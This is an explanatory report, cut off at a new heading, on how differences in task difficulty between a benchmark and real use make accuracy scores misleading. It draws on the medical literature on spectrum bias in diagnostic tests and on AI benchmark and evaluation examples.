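# Why benchmark accuracy fails to transfer when the difficulty of real tasks differs

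## A benchmark score is an average over a particular mix of items

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The items may be exam questions, programming tasks or conversations with a user, and the result is usually a single figure, accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. People want that figure mostly for what it suggests about deployment, when users bring their own tasks to the system. A reader who sees a score of 87% will tend to expect the system to succeed on about 87% of their own tasks.

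Every benchmark has a mix of easy and hard items, and every deployment has its own mix. If the two differ, the benchmark score misstates the success rate in use and can be far off, even when the scoring was correct and the system works exactly as it did in the test. Clinical epidemiologists found the same problem with medical tests in the 1970s and named it spectrum bias.

### Who relies on a single figure

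Buyers sometimes have little to go on besides an advertised accuracy score. The company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In a complaint of April 2025, the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, cited independent tests that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, close to a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the model behind the product could classify only academic writing effectively, while Workado sold it to consumers at large. The FTC's final order forbids the company to make such claims without competent and reliable evidence. Even if the 98% was a fair result on academic text, which the FTC never accepted, it did not predict accuracy on other kinds of writing. The academic and general-purpose texts differed in type, not in difficulty as such, so the case is closely related to the problem in this report but not a pure example of it.

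Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions of use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out. The duty starts in December 2027 for systems covered by the Act's Annex III and in August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The sentence that sets this requirement does not specify which cases the accuracy figure should average over.

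Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists certifying that a system is safe among the typical uses of a score, along with deploying a model and ranking laboratories.

Many professionals are already wary of benchmark scores. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners in academia, policy and industry about how they choose between models. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one, and those working on products and policy often found existing benchmarks insufficient and built internal ones. Their caution is reasonable, but being cautious doesn't let them estimate how far off a public score might be, or in which direction.

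### Difficulty and the difficulty mix

An item's difficulty is how likely a system or person is to fail it. It can be measured by the time a human needs, the share of humans who fail, the share of AI models that fail, or experts' ratings of what the item demands. These measures can disagree, so the scale needs to be stated. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard when measured by human error but trivial for a calculator. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) similarly notes that a success probability measures difficulty only relative to one agent and one grader, and the same task may be easier or harder for another agent.

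Once we have a difficulty scale, we can sort items into levels. The share of items at each level is the difficulty mix. Benchmarks and deployments each have a difficulty mix, and the target mix is the mix of the deployment we want to make a claim about.

### The weighted average

The link between the mix and the score is simple arithmetic:

**Overall accuracy = the sum, over all difficulty levels, of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)**

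This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of benchmark items, however they are divided into difficulty levels. For example, a model that gets 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones right will score differently on two benchmarks with different proportions of easy and hard items.

| Mix | From easy items | From hard items | Overall accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.80 × 95% = 76% | 0.20 × 55% = 11% | 87% | 13% |
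| Deployment: 40% easy, 60% hard | 0.40 × 95% = 38% | 0.60 × 55% = 33% | 71% | 29% |

The model's accuracy on easy tasks is the same in both rows, and so is its accuracy on hard tasks. Yet its overall error rate more than doubles, so a user who planned for 13 failures in a hundred tasks will see 29. Someone who saw only the two totals might well conclude that the model had deteriorated after release or that the developer had inflated the score.

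With two difficulty levels, the fall in accuracy equals the drop in the share of easy tasks (40 percentage points) times the gap between the model's accuracy on easy and hard tasks (also 40 points), which gives 16 points. Overall accuracy therefore changes only if the two mixes differ and the model's accuracy varies with difficulty.

The second row assumes that the deployment's hard tasks are about as hard for the model as the benchmark's hard items, and the easy ones about as easy. Real tasks may differ from test items in many other ways, such as missing information or unfamiliar tools, and the identity alone cannot rule those out. It shows how much accuracy can fall when only the mix changes.

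Milletarì and Kundu at Microsoft give an even smaller example using an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions with software tools. Their agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If users bring the first task three times out of four, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If they bring the second task three times out of four instead, the same agent succeeds 65% of the time.

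Real difficulty has more than two levels. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place every item on a continuous difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and describe a model by its accuracy curve, which gives its expected success rate at each point on the scale. The benchmark score is the average of that curve over the difficulties of the benchmark's items, with each item counting equally. If a deployment has a different mix of difficulties, its expected accuracy is the average of the same curve over that mix. Sun and colleagues call the difference between the two mixes "measure mismatch", where "measure" is the mathematical term for a way of spreading weight along a scale.

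They also estimated the difficulty of each item in 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields, using the results of a range of language models. They then compared each benchmark's mix of difficulties with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to produce an even spread. ScienceQA, a set of science questions, was furthest from an even spread at 0.178, and CORE-Bench Hard, a set of agent tasks, was closest at 0.036.

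The result shows that popular benchmarks weight difficulty quite differently from one another, which a reader cannot tell from the scores. Sun and colleagues defend an even spread of difficulty only as a neutral standard for cases where nobody knows the target mix, and they do not count unevenness as a fault where it suits the purpose of the evaluation. An uneven spread in those 10 benchmarks is therefore not evidence that they misstate performance in any particular deployment.

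Many coding benchmarks test whether an agent can repair a reported fault in a software project. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes the risk of filling such a benchmark with compact repairs, each confined to one spot in a small project. The benchmark would then contain few tasks that require searching a large codebase or coordinating changes in several places, and the overall solve rate would not reveal this. A company whose engineers mostly face such tasks would expect too much of the agent if it used the solve rate as a forecast.

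### Benchmarks that understate performance

A benchmark score can also underestimate success in deployment. Suppose the benchmark is the hard collection, with 40% easy items, and the deployment is routine work, with 80% easy tasks. The model scores 71% on the benchmark but succeeds on 87% of the deployment tasks. A buyer who needed 80% success and relied on the score would have rejected a system that met the requirement.

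This happens by design in safety testing, where a test that every model passes is of little use. OpenAI builds its disallowed-content tests from difficult conversations, based on cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the model's testing and safeguards, reports a harassment score of 0.822 on this set, so roughly 18% of the graded outputs broke the rules. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the new replies automatically. From these it estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy.

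The 18% is a share of conversations that OpenAI picked because they were challenging in this category, while the 0.056% is a share of all turns, and most ordinary turns presumably give a model no occasion to harass anyone. The ratio between them therefore doesn't measure the effect of difficulty. OpenAI also called the traffic estimates experimental at the time. Still, a safety team would be very wrong to take 18% as the rate to expect in use, or 0.056% as the model's failure rate under difficult prompts.

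OpenAI says as much itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, repeats the caution that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average production traffic. Two months earlier, for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had again reported the two kinds of test separately, with a forecast from simulated traffic of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. (A revised method lies behind that forecast, so it does not show an improvement on GPT-5.5.)

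### Why a larger or more precise test does not close the gap

Testing on more items of the same mix makes a benchmark score more precise, but it doesn't correct for a different mix of tasks in deployment. Suppose the benchmark in the example has 500 items and the model attempts each one once. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which items came up and how the model answered, runs from about 84% to 90%. With 50,000 items, it narrows to between 86.7% and 87.3%. The success rate in the deployment is 71%, which is outside both ranges.

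The formula for the uncertainty makes the reason plain. Milletarì and Kundu treat a benchmark's tasks as independent draws from a larger population of tasks and derive

**Variance of the measured pass rate = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) ÷ number of tasks**

The first term reflects that some tasks are harder than others. The second reflects that a model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, and it shrinks as the number of attempts per task grows. In the example, the first term is 0.0256 and the second is 0.0875 for a single attempt. Ten attempts at each of the 500 items would cut the margin of error from 2.9 percentage points to 1.6, and unlimited attempts would cut it to 1.4. More items would reduce it further. But the formula does not include the deployment's share of hard tasks, so reducing either term cannot move the estimate from 87% towards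 71%. Milletarì and Kundu write that "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". Stanford AIMS Lab likewise concludes that larger item pools and better estimators reduce only the error in estimating performance on the benchmark's own distribution.

Extra items help if the evaluator sorts them by difficulty, because they make the 95% and 55% estimates more precise. Those two figures carry over to a new mix as long as the difficulty levels mean the same thing there. The benefit disappears when the evaluator publishes only the overall score.

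### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Part of the confusion is that "accuracy" can refer to more than one quantity. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026), guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items of a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. According to NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, evaluators often report a single proportion of correct answers without making clear which they mean.

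The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy affects the margin of error. Someone interested only in the 500 items at hand can ignore the variance between items. In the running example, with one attempt per item, the margin is 2.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.9 for generalized accuracy. With ten attempts, the margins are 0.8 and 1.6. NIST analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals were also wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger population of similar ones. The statistical model that NIST recommends also estimates each question's difficulty, and these estimates were only weakly related to the labels that the question writers had given.

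Neither benchmark accuracy nor generalized accuracy measures accuracy in a deployment with a different mix of items. Benchmark accuracy in the example is 87% because 80% of the items are easy. Generalized accuracy is also 87%, because a population of "similar" items has the same share of easy ones. The two would have different margins of error, but neither would match the example's 71% accuracy in deployment. Generalized accuracy would match the success rate in use only if the benchmark's items were in effect a random sample of users' tasks. An evaluator needs information about those tasks to establish this, however many benchmark results there are.

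## Why a medical test's accuracy depends on the patients tested

By the 1970s, several diagnostic tests had shown excellent results at first and then proved worthless in practice. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of studies to find out why and identified two faults. Some researchers had chosen too narrow a range of people, with or without the disease, which could make a test look better than it was. Others had let the test result and the final diagnosis influence each other, so the two agreed too often. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium (NBT) test for bacterial infection.

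Two figures usually describe how accurate such a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Jacob Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947, according to Feinstein, in *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. Prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease, ties them to overall accuracy:

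**Overall accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity**

A test's overall accuracy is an average of its sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of sick and healthy people tested, just as a benchmark score is a weighted average of accuracy on hard and easy items. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately seems to solve the problem of a changing mix. A clinic that sees fewer sick people than the study did can put its own prevalence into the formula and keep the study's sensitivity and specificity.

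That works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group of patients to the next. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (2017) recounts that Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, who pioneered the mathematics of diagnosis, assumed they do. The article also points out that the usual definition of sensitivity doesn't specify which population the sick people come from. The population matters because some sick people are much easier to diagnose than others. Sensitivity is an average over mild and severe cases, and specificity is an average over healthy people and people with conditions that resemble the disease.

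### Two tests that disappointed

Phil Gold and colleagues found a substance called CEA in cancers of the digestive system and in the fetal gut. Their blood test detected it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and did not detect it in healthy people or in patients with diseases of other organs. But doctors would want to use the test on people with bowel complaints, many of whom have something other than cancer.

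*Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) describes the Cleveland Clinic's attempt to reproduce the result. With Gold's method and reagents, the test detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. After technical changes, it detected 46 of 56, or 82%. But it was also positive in 28 of 38 patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis, none of whom showed any sign of cancer in their tissue. It was positive in two of 14 healthy people.

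The specificity of the improved test depended on which people without cancer were tested. It was 86% among the healthy volunteers and 26% among the patients with inflamed bowels, although the same laboratory tested both groups with the same procedure. The groups were small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Severity also mattered within a single illness. Another team had tested 41 patients with colitis and found only one positive result, in a patient who turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought the difference in results might be because their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other team's came from an outpatient clinic.

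The mix of patients explains only part of the disappointing results. Technical problems had left only 60% of the first Cleveland samples fit for study, and LeBel and colleagues suspected that the test also detected substances related to CEA. They found no link between tumour stage and blood CEA levels, although the other team had reported one.

Results were also poor when researchers tested people whom nobody suspected of having cancer. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood from 956 elderly people in Busselton, Western Australia, and checked their health records for the next four years. Six of the 44 people who tested positive died of cancers associated with CEA, and 15 of the 44 were heavy smokers. Among the 912 who tested negative, 18 developed such a cancer, though not all 18 were necessarily misses because some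 of the cancers may have begun after the blood test. Most of the people who tested positive had no known cancer, even after an examination of 21 of them who seemed well found two more cases.

CEA is now used mainly to monitor patients after treatment and remains unsuitable on its own for screening people at average risk, according to *Comprehensive Landscape of Diagnostic, Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from January 2026. Researchers have also tried measuring CEA in stool. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer* (2023) found that every study of the stool test had used patients already diagnosed with cancer, the design that Ransohoff and Feinstein had warned about 45 years earlier.

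The NBT test uses a dye that certain white blood cells alter chemically. Laboratories took a high share of such cells as a sign of bacterial infection. *Routine application of the nitroblue tetrazolium test in the clinical laboratory* (1973) compared 56 patients who had confirmed or presumed bacterial infections with 60 healthy people. A doctor with a feverish patient needs to know whether the cause is bacterial or something else, and a comparison with healthy people cannot help to determine that.

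*The Histochemical Nitroblue Tetrazolium Reduction Test in the Differential Diagnosis* (1971) covered a wider range of people, 296 in all. The test was positive in 83% of patients with acute bacterial infections and 4% of patients without an infection, excluding people with haemophilia or brittle-bone disease and relatives of people with brittle-bone disease. These excluded groups often had high readings without being infected, so a hospital with many such patients would have had a false-positive rate well above 4%.

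### How a cut-off creates hard cases

Many diseases have no natural boundary between having them and not having them, so doctors have to choose a cutoff. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use simulations to explain how this affects a test's accuracy. They adapted an approach that Hermann Brenner and Olaf Gefeller published in 1997.

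A disease can be defined by a threshold on some trait. Diabetes, for example, begins at a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 millimoles per litre. The test measures a person's true glucose with some error. A person whose true value is far above 7.0 will test positive even if the reading is somewhat off, but a person just above 7.0 can easily get a reading below it. A wrong result is therefore most likely for people whose true value is close to the threshold, on either side.

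Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that people with diabetes have one of three true glucose levels:

| True glucose | Chance that the test misses the diabetes | Share of diabetics, hospital clinic | Share of diabetics, screening programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 42% | 10% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 16% | 20% | 30% |
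| 9.0 | under 0.01% | 70% | 20% |
| **Sensitivity of the test** | | **93%** | **74%** |

The test is equally precise in both places. Its sensitivity is 19 points lower in the screening programme only because more of the diabetics there are close to the threshold. Specificity also depends on how close the healthy people are to the threshold, since a healthy person at 6.9 has a 42% chance of a false alarm and one at 5.0 has almost none.

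Usher-Smith and colleagues first simulated a population whose true values form a single bell curve, and moved the curve up or down while keeping the threshold at 7. When the curve is low, only its upper tail crosses the threshold. Most sick people are then just above it, so sensitivity is low, while most healthy people are far below it, so specificity is high. As the curve moves up, more people have the disease, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by 30% over the range of the simulation. A test developed on hospital patients will therefore typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it for screening.

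A second simulation shows that a test's accuracy can differ between populations with the same prevalence. In this simulation, the sick and the healthy form two separate humps, with few people near the threshold between them. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve at the same prevalence. By the formula for overall accuracy, the test is wrong for 1.2% of people in the two-hump population and 7% in the single-curve population, almost six times as many.

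Researchers can create the two-hump population without meaning to, by recruiting sick people from a hospital and healthy people from the community. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who very likely are not. The wider community also includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy, when pregnancy is hardest to detect.

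Some cases are hard because a different illness can make the patient test positive, not because they are borderline. Few markers are specific to one disease. A hormone that helps doctors diagnose heart failure, for example, may also be high in patients with kidney failure. The colitis patients in Cleveland were hard cases of this kind, because their illness raised the same marker as cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity would stay constant only if either the disease were truly all-or-nothing or the test were perfect, and if misclassification were equally likely in people with and without the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues consider these conditions rare.

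### What a positive result means to a doctor

Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe an imaginary family doctor, Dr B, who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs, sore throats and similar symptoms. About 10% of such patients have a bacterial infection.

Dr B finds two studies. One is a case-control study, in which researchers select sick people and healthy people separately. It compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. The other study tested a general population in which 10% had an infection, and reported 72% and 92%. For 1,000 of Dr B's patients, the two studies predict quite different results:

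| Source of the figures | Infected patients flagged | Uninfected patients flagged | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control study | 97 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 97 ÷ 124 = 78% |
| General population | 72 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 72 ÷ 144 = 50% |

If Dr B gives antibiotics to everyone who tests positive, half of them will not need the drug, whereas Dr B expected about one in five from the case-control study. The test will also miss 28 infections per 1,000 patients instead of three. Overall accuracy falls only from 97% to 90%, which obscures much of this.

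Many doctors know that they must adjust for prevalence, but in this example that adjustment corrects only part of the overestimate. In the case-control study, where 40% of participants were infected, a positive result would have been right about 96% of the time. Using the correct prevalence of 10% lowers this to 78%. The further drop to 50% comes from the change in sensitivity and specificity, which Dr B could not have worked out from prevalence and the case-control results.

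### The same test on an easier and a harder mix

Dr B's figures are hypothetical, but the COVID-19 pandemic provided a real case. In early 2020, the developers of antibody tests had to make do with the blood they could get. Their positive samples came from people with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and their negative samples dated from before the pandemic. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, estimated how much such a choice can flatter a test. (One of the authors was the same Olaf Gefeller who had co-written the 1997 paper.)

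The researchers chose 856 people from a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, Germany, and compared their results on several antibody tests with those from a neutralisation assay, a laboratory measure of how well a person's blood blocks the virus. A neutralisation value of 20 or more counted as positive. They weighted the results to represent all 4,185 people with complete data. Then they dropped the 241 samples with neutralisation values between 1 and 100 and repeated the calculation on the 615 clear-cut ones.

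| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| The researchers' own test (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The YHLO test missed 14.7% of positive samples in the full set and 4.1% in the clear-cut set, with no change to the test or the blood. The figures for the clear-cut samples were close to those the manufacturers had reported. The researchers had chosen in advance which range of values to exclude and ran the analysis only once, so they did not search for a striking result. Specificity barely changed, presumably because most people who had never had the virus had results far from the cut-off.

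Part of the improvement may come from more accurate labels rather than easier samples, because the neutralisation assay is also sometimes wrong, most often near its own cut-off. Dropping the borderline samples will have removed some cases in which the assay was wrong and the antibody test was right.

The mix of patients can also differ without anyone selecting them badly. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, in patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from both countries under the microscope. The researchers used PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA, to establish who was infected.

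The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96.2%) but in only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%). Lunet and colleagues think the number of bacteria explains the difference. Small numbers of bacteria are easy to miss under a microscope, and among patients who were positive on both tests, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only a mild infection, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese.

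Lunet and colleagues checked other explanations. More of the Mozambicans had already taken treatment against the bacterium, but excluding treated patients made almost no difference. The laboratories also used a less reliable method to process the Mozambican samples for PCR, but if that method missed infections, the true sensitivity in Mozambique would have been even lower. The evidence for a difference in severity is good, but the study did not measure how much of the 30-point gap that difference explains.

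### How large the effect usually is

People publish striking cases, so these are a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) looked for the effect in 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. A higher ratio means a better test.

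The diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people as in studies of ordinary groups of patients. This was the largest overestimate for any feature of study design examined. The median diagnostic odds ratio across all the studies was 30, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each. Multiplying 30 by 4.9 would make the same test appear to have about 92% for each.

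But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no overestimate or with an enormous one. Only five of the 487 studies had this design, and they came from two meta-analyses. The overestimate was severe for a test for one type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The other 37 case-control studies had a ratio of 1.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.4. This fits the idea that the problem comes from using extreme groups rather than from recruiting sick and healthy people separately, but the intervals are too wide to settle it. The ratio was 0.9 in the 85 studies that Rutjes and colleagues classed as posing a "limited challenge", so not every sign of an easier test went with better results.

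In Dr B's example, the diagnostic odds ratio is about 1,045 when sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, and about 30 when they are 72% and 92%, a 35-fold difference. That is near the top of the interval that Rutjes and colleagues found and far above their best estimate, so the example is worse than usual. But large differences do occur. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms of a rupture than in studies of people without them.

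Selecting patients can also make a test look worse. When researchers chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, the diagnostic odds ratio was half as high (interval 0.3 to 0.9) as when they chose patients by symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that patients who obviously have the disease may skip the test, and that doctors may never order it for those who very probably don't, which would leave mostly uncertain cases. If they are right, the referred patients are a harder mix, like the tasks in a deliberately difficult benchmark.

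### What prevalence can and cannot reveal

Studies often don't describe how severe their patients' disease was, but readers can usually see what share of patients had it. This share, the prevalence, could therefore be a rough clue to the mix of severity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. The shifts within a meta-analysis ranged from 0 to 40 points. For one type of CT scan for blood clots in the lungs, as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, specificity fell from 97% to 58% and sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%.

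Sensitivity also varied with prevalence in a much larger analysis of 6,909 studies from 92 reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The studies with the highest prevalence had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a sick person as those with the lowest, and 0.47 times the odds of clearing a healthy one. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at the lowest prevalence would have about 85% and 81% at the highest. The analysis excluded case-control studies, so they did not affect this result. Only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed the spectrum of patients as a possible reason for differences in accuracy, and only seven broke their results down by prevalence.

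These trends match the single-bell-curve simulation, but they don't prove that the patient mix is responsible. Researchers calculate sensitivity from sick people alone and specificity from healthy people alone, so adding more of either cannot by itself change the figures. Something else must differ between places with high and low prevalence, and there are several possible explanations.

One reason a test's measured accuracy varies with prevalence is that the reference standard, the method researchers use to establish who has the disease, can be wrong. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in every group of patients. Researchers check it against a reference standard that is right for 95% of sick people and 95% of healthy people, and the two methods make their mistakes independently. At a prevalence of 50%, the test will appear to have a sensitivity of 86%. At 10%, its apparent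 sensitivity will be only 64%, because about a third of the people the reference standard labels as sick are healthy, and most of them correctly test negative. Apparent specificity will rise from 86% to almost 90% as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%.

So an imperfect reference standard can produce both trends even if patients are equally hard to diagnose everywhere. The errors in this example distort sensitivity more than specificity, but specificity changed more in the Cochrane data, so errors of this kind are unlikely to be the full explanation. A reference standard that mostly misses sick people would distort specificity more.

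The expectations of the person reading the test may also explain why accuracy differs between groups of patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smears from 1,781 women. Of the women who had come for routine screening, 5% had the disease, compared with 62% of those at a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear. Pathologists first read each smear in the normal way. Pathologists who did not know the woman's history then read it twice more and had to agree on a result.

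| Reading | Women | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Screening | 70% | 94% |
| Normal | Referral clinic | 93% | 60% |
| Blind, with consensus | Screening | 75% | 92% |
| Blind, with consensus | Referral clinic | 89% | 77% |

Specificity was 34 points lower at the referral clinic in the normal reading, but only 15 points lower in the blind reading. The gap in sensitivity shrank from 23 points to 14. Elie and Coste conclude that knowing a woman's history influenced the normal reading, which is the second fault Ransohoff and Feinstein had warned about. The consensus procedure may also have contributed. The differences that remain in the blind reading are still considerable, and the patient mix is a plausible reason for them.

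A test's accuracy can also differ between groups with similar prevalence. In the *Helicobacter* study, PCR detected infection in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambican patients. A doctor who compared only those figures would have expected the microscope test to work about equally well in both countries.

### Spectrum bias or spectrum effect

The phrase "spectrum bias" grew out of Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion, though they did not use it, and some researchers have since objected to it. Mulherin and Miller raised the question in a 2002 paper, and Usher-Smith and colleagues agree with them in preferring "spectrum effect", because accuracy naturally varies between groups of patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the further reason that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Nobody made a mistake in the *Helicobacter* study,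 though the word "bias" suggests that someone did.

Elie and Coste keep both terms but give them different meanings, following a 2004 paper by Goehring and colleagues. They call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and call it a spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios differ too. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result changes the odds that a patient has the disease. It is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) for a positive result, and (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity for a negative one. The distinction matters in practice because, if the likelihood ratios are the same in both groups, a doctor who ignores the difference between the groups will still reach the right probability of disease.

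The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either of these changes, at least one likelihood ratio must change too. A spectrum effect without bias can then only mean that the likelihood ratio changed for just one of the two test results, or that the change was too small for the study to detect. In the blind reading of the smears, the likelihood ratio of a positive result was 9.0 for screening and 3.9 for the referral clinic, but Elie and Coste did not count the setting as a source of bias there because it was no longer significant once they had accounted for other factors. A doctor at the referral clinic who used the screening figure would still overestimate the odds of disease by more than a factor of two.

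A simpler usage avoids this problem by calling any change in accuracy between one mix of patients and another a spectrum effect, whatever its cause. The effect becomes a bias when a study's mix misrepresents the patients for whom the test is intended. Whether a figure is biased then depends on what someone uses it for, which is why researchers following STARD, the medical guideline for reporting such studies, are meant to describe how severe their participants' disease was. Dr B's 97% is a fair result for telling infected ear, nose and throat patients from orthopaedic patients, but it is biased if applied to people who see a family doctor with a sore throat.

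## What makes a task hard for an AI system, and how difficulty is measured

The medical finding also applies to AI if we treat the AI system as the medical test and each benchmark item as a patient in the accuracy study. Deployment then corresponds to the clinic where doctors will use the test, and a hard item corresponds to a borderline patient, whom the test may well misclassify.

Advanced disease is dangerous but usually simple to diagnose, so a study full of severe cases is like a benchmark full of easy items. The difficulty of a case also depends on the diagnostic test, just as the difficulty of a task depends on the AI system. The colitis patients in Cleveland, for example, were hard cases for the CEA blood test but not for a pathologist who examined their tissue.

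### Detectors and open-ended tasks

The analogy is exact when the AI system is itself a detector. It sorts cases into two classes, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off, so it has a sensitivity and a specificity like any medical test. *TextFake* (2026) reports how well several detectors of AI-generated images perform on text-heavy images. DFFreq correctly identified 99.6% of the real images but only 32.5% of the fakes. SPAI correctly identified 87.5% of the real images and 45.4% of the fakes. According to *TextFake*, the detectors' cut-offs suit the natural images in earlier benchmarks, where the traces of AI generation are more obvious. If so, fakes with faint traces are the equivalent of mild disease. Text-heavy images also differ from natural images in other ways, so faint traces may not explain every miss.

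Overall accuracy would hide this weakness. DFFreq is right 66% of the time if half the images are fake and 96% of the time if one in 20 is fake, even though it misses two-thirds of the fakes in both cases.

The analogy is looser for open-ended tasks, such as writing a program or planning a project. These tasks have no healthy and diseased classes, so a system has one success rate at each level of difficulty instead of a sensitivity and a specificity. They also have no single trait, like blood glucose, with a known cut-off. A programming task may be hard because the codebase is large, the request is ambiguous or the language is obscure.

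A shift towards harder tasks can lower an AI system's success rate further than a shift towards borderline patients can lower a medical test's. A test like the one Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated is wrong most often for people right at the cut-off, and even for them it is wrong only about half the time. An AI system's failure rate can keep rising with difficulty until the system fails every time.

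In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) apply the medical term to an AI benchmark, calling RadLE "deliberately spectrum-biased" because two radiologists picked its 50 X-ray, CT and MRI cases to be difficult. They criticize earlier image collections for containing too many common conditions with clear signs. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 30% on RadLE, the best result among five AI models, while specialists scored 83% and trainees 45%. Those models are now old, and even then the 30% score did not estimate GPT-5's accuracy on an ordinary day's scans.

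The RadLE cases are hard in a different way from those of borderline patients. Datta and colleagues excluded cases that several diagnoses could fit and kept those with one definite diagnosis that takes expertise to recognize.

### Difficulty for people

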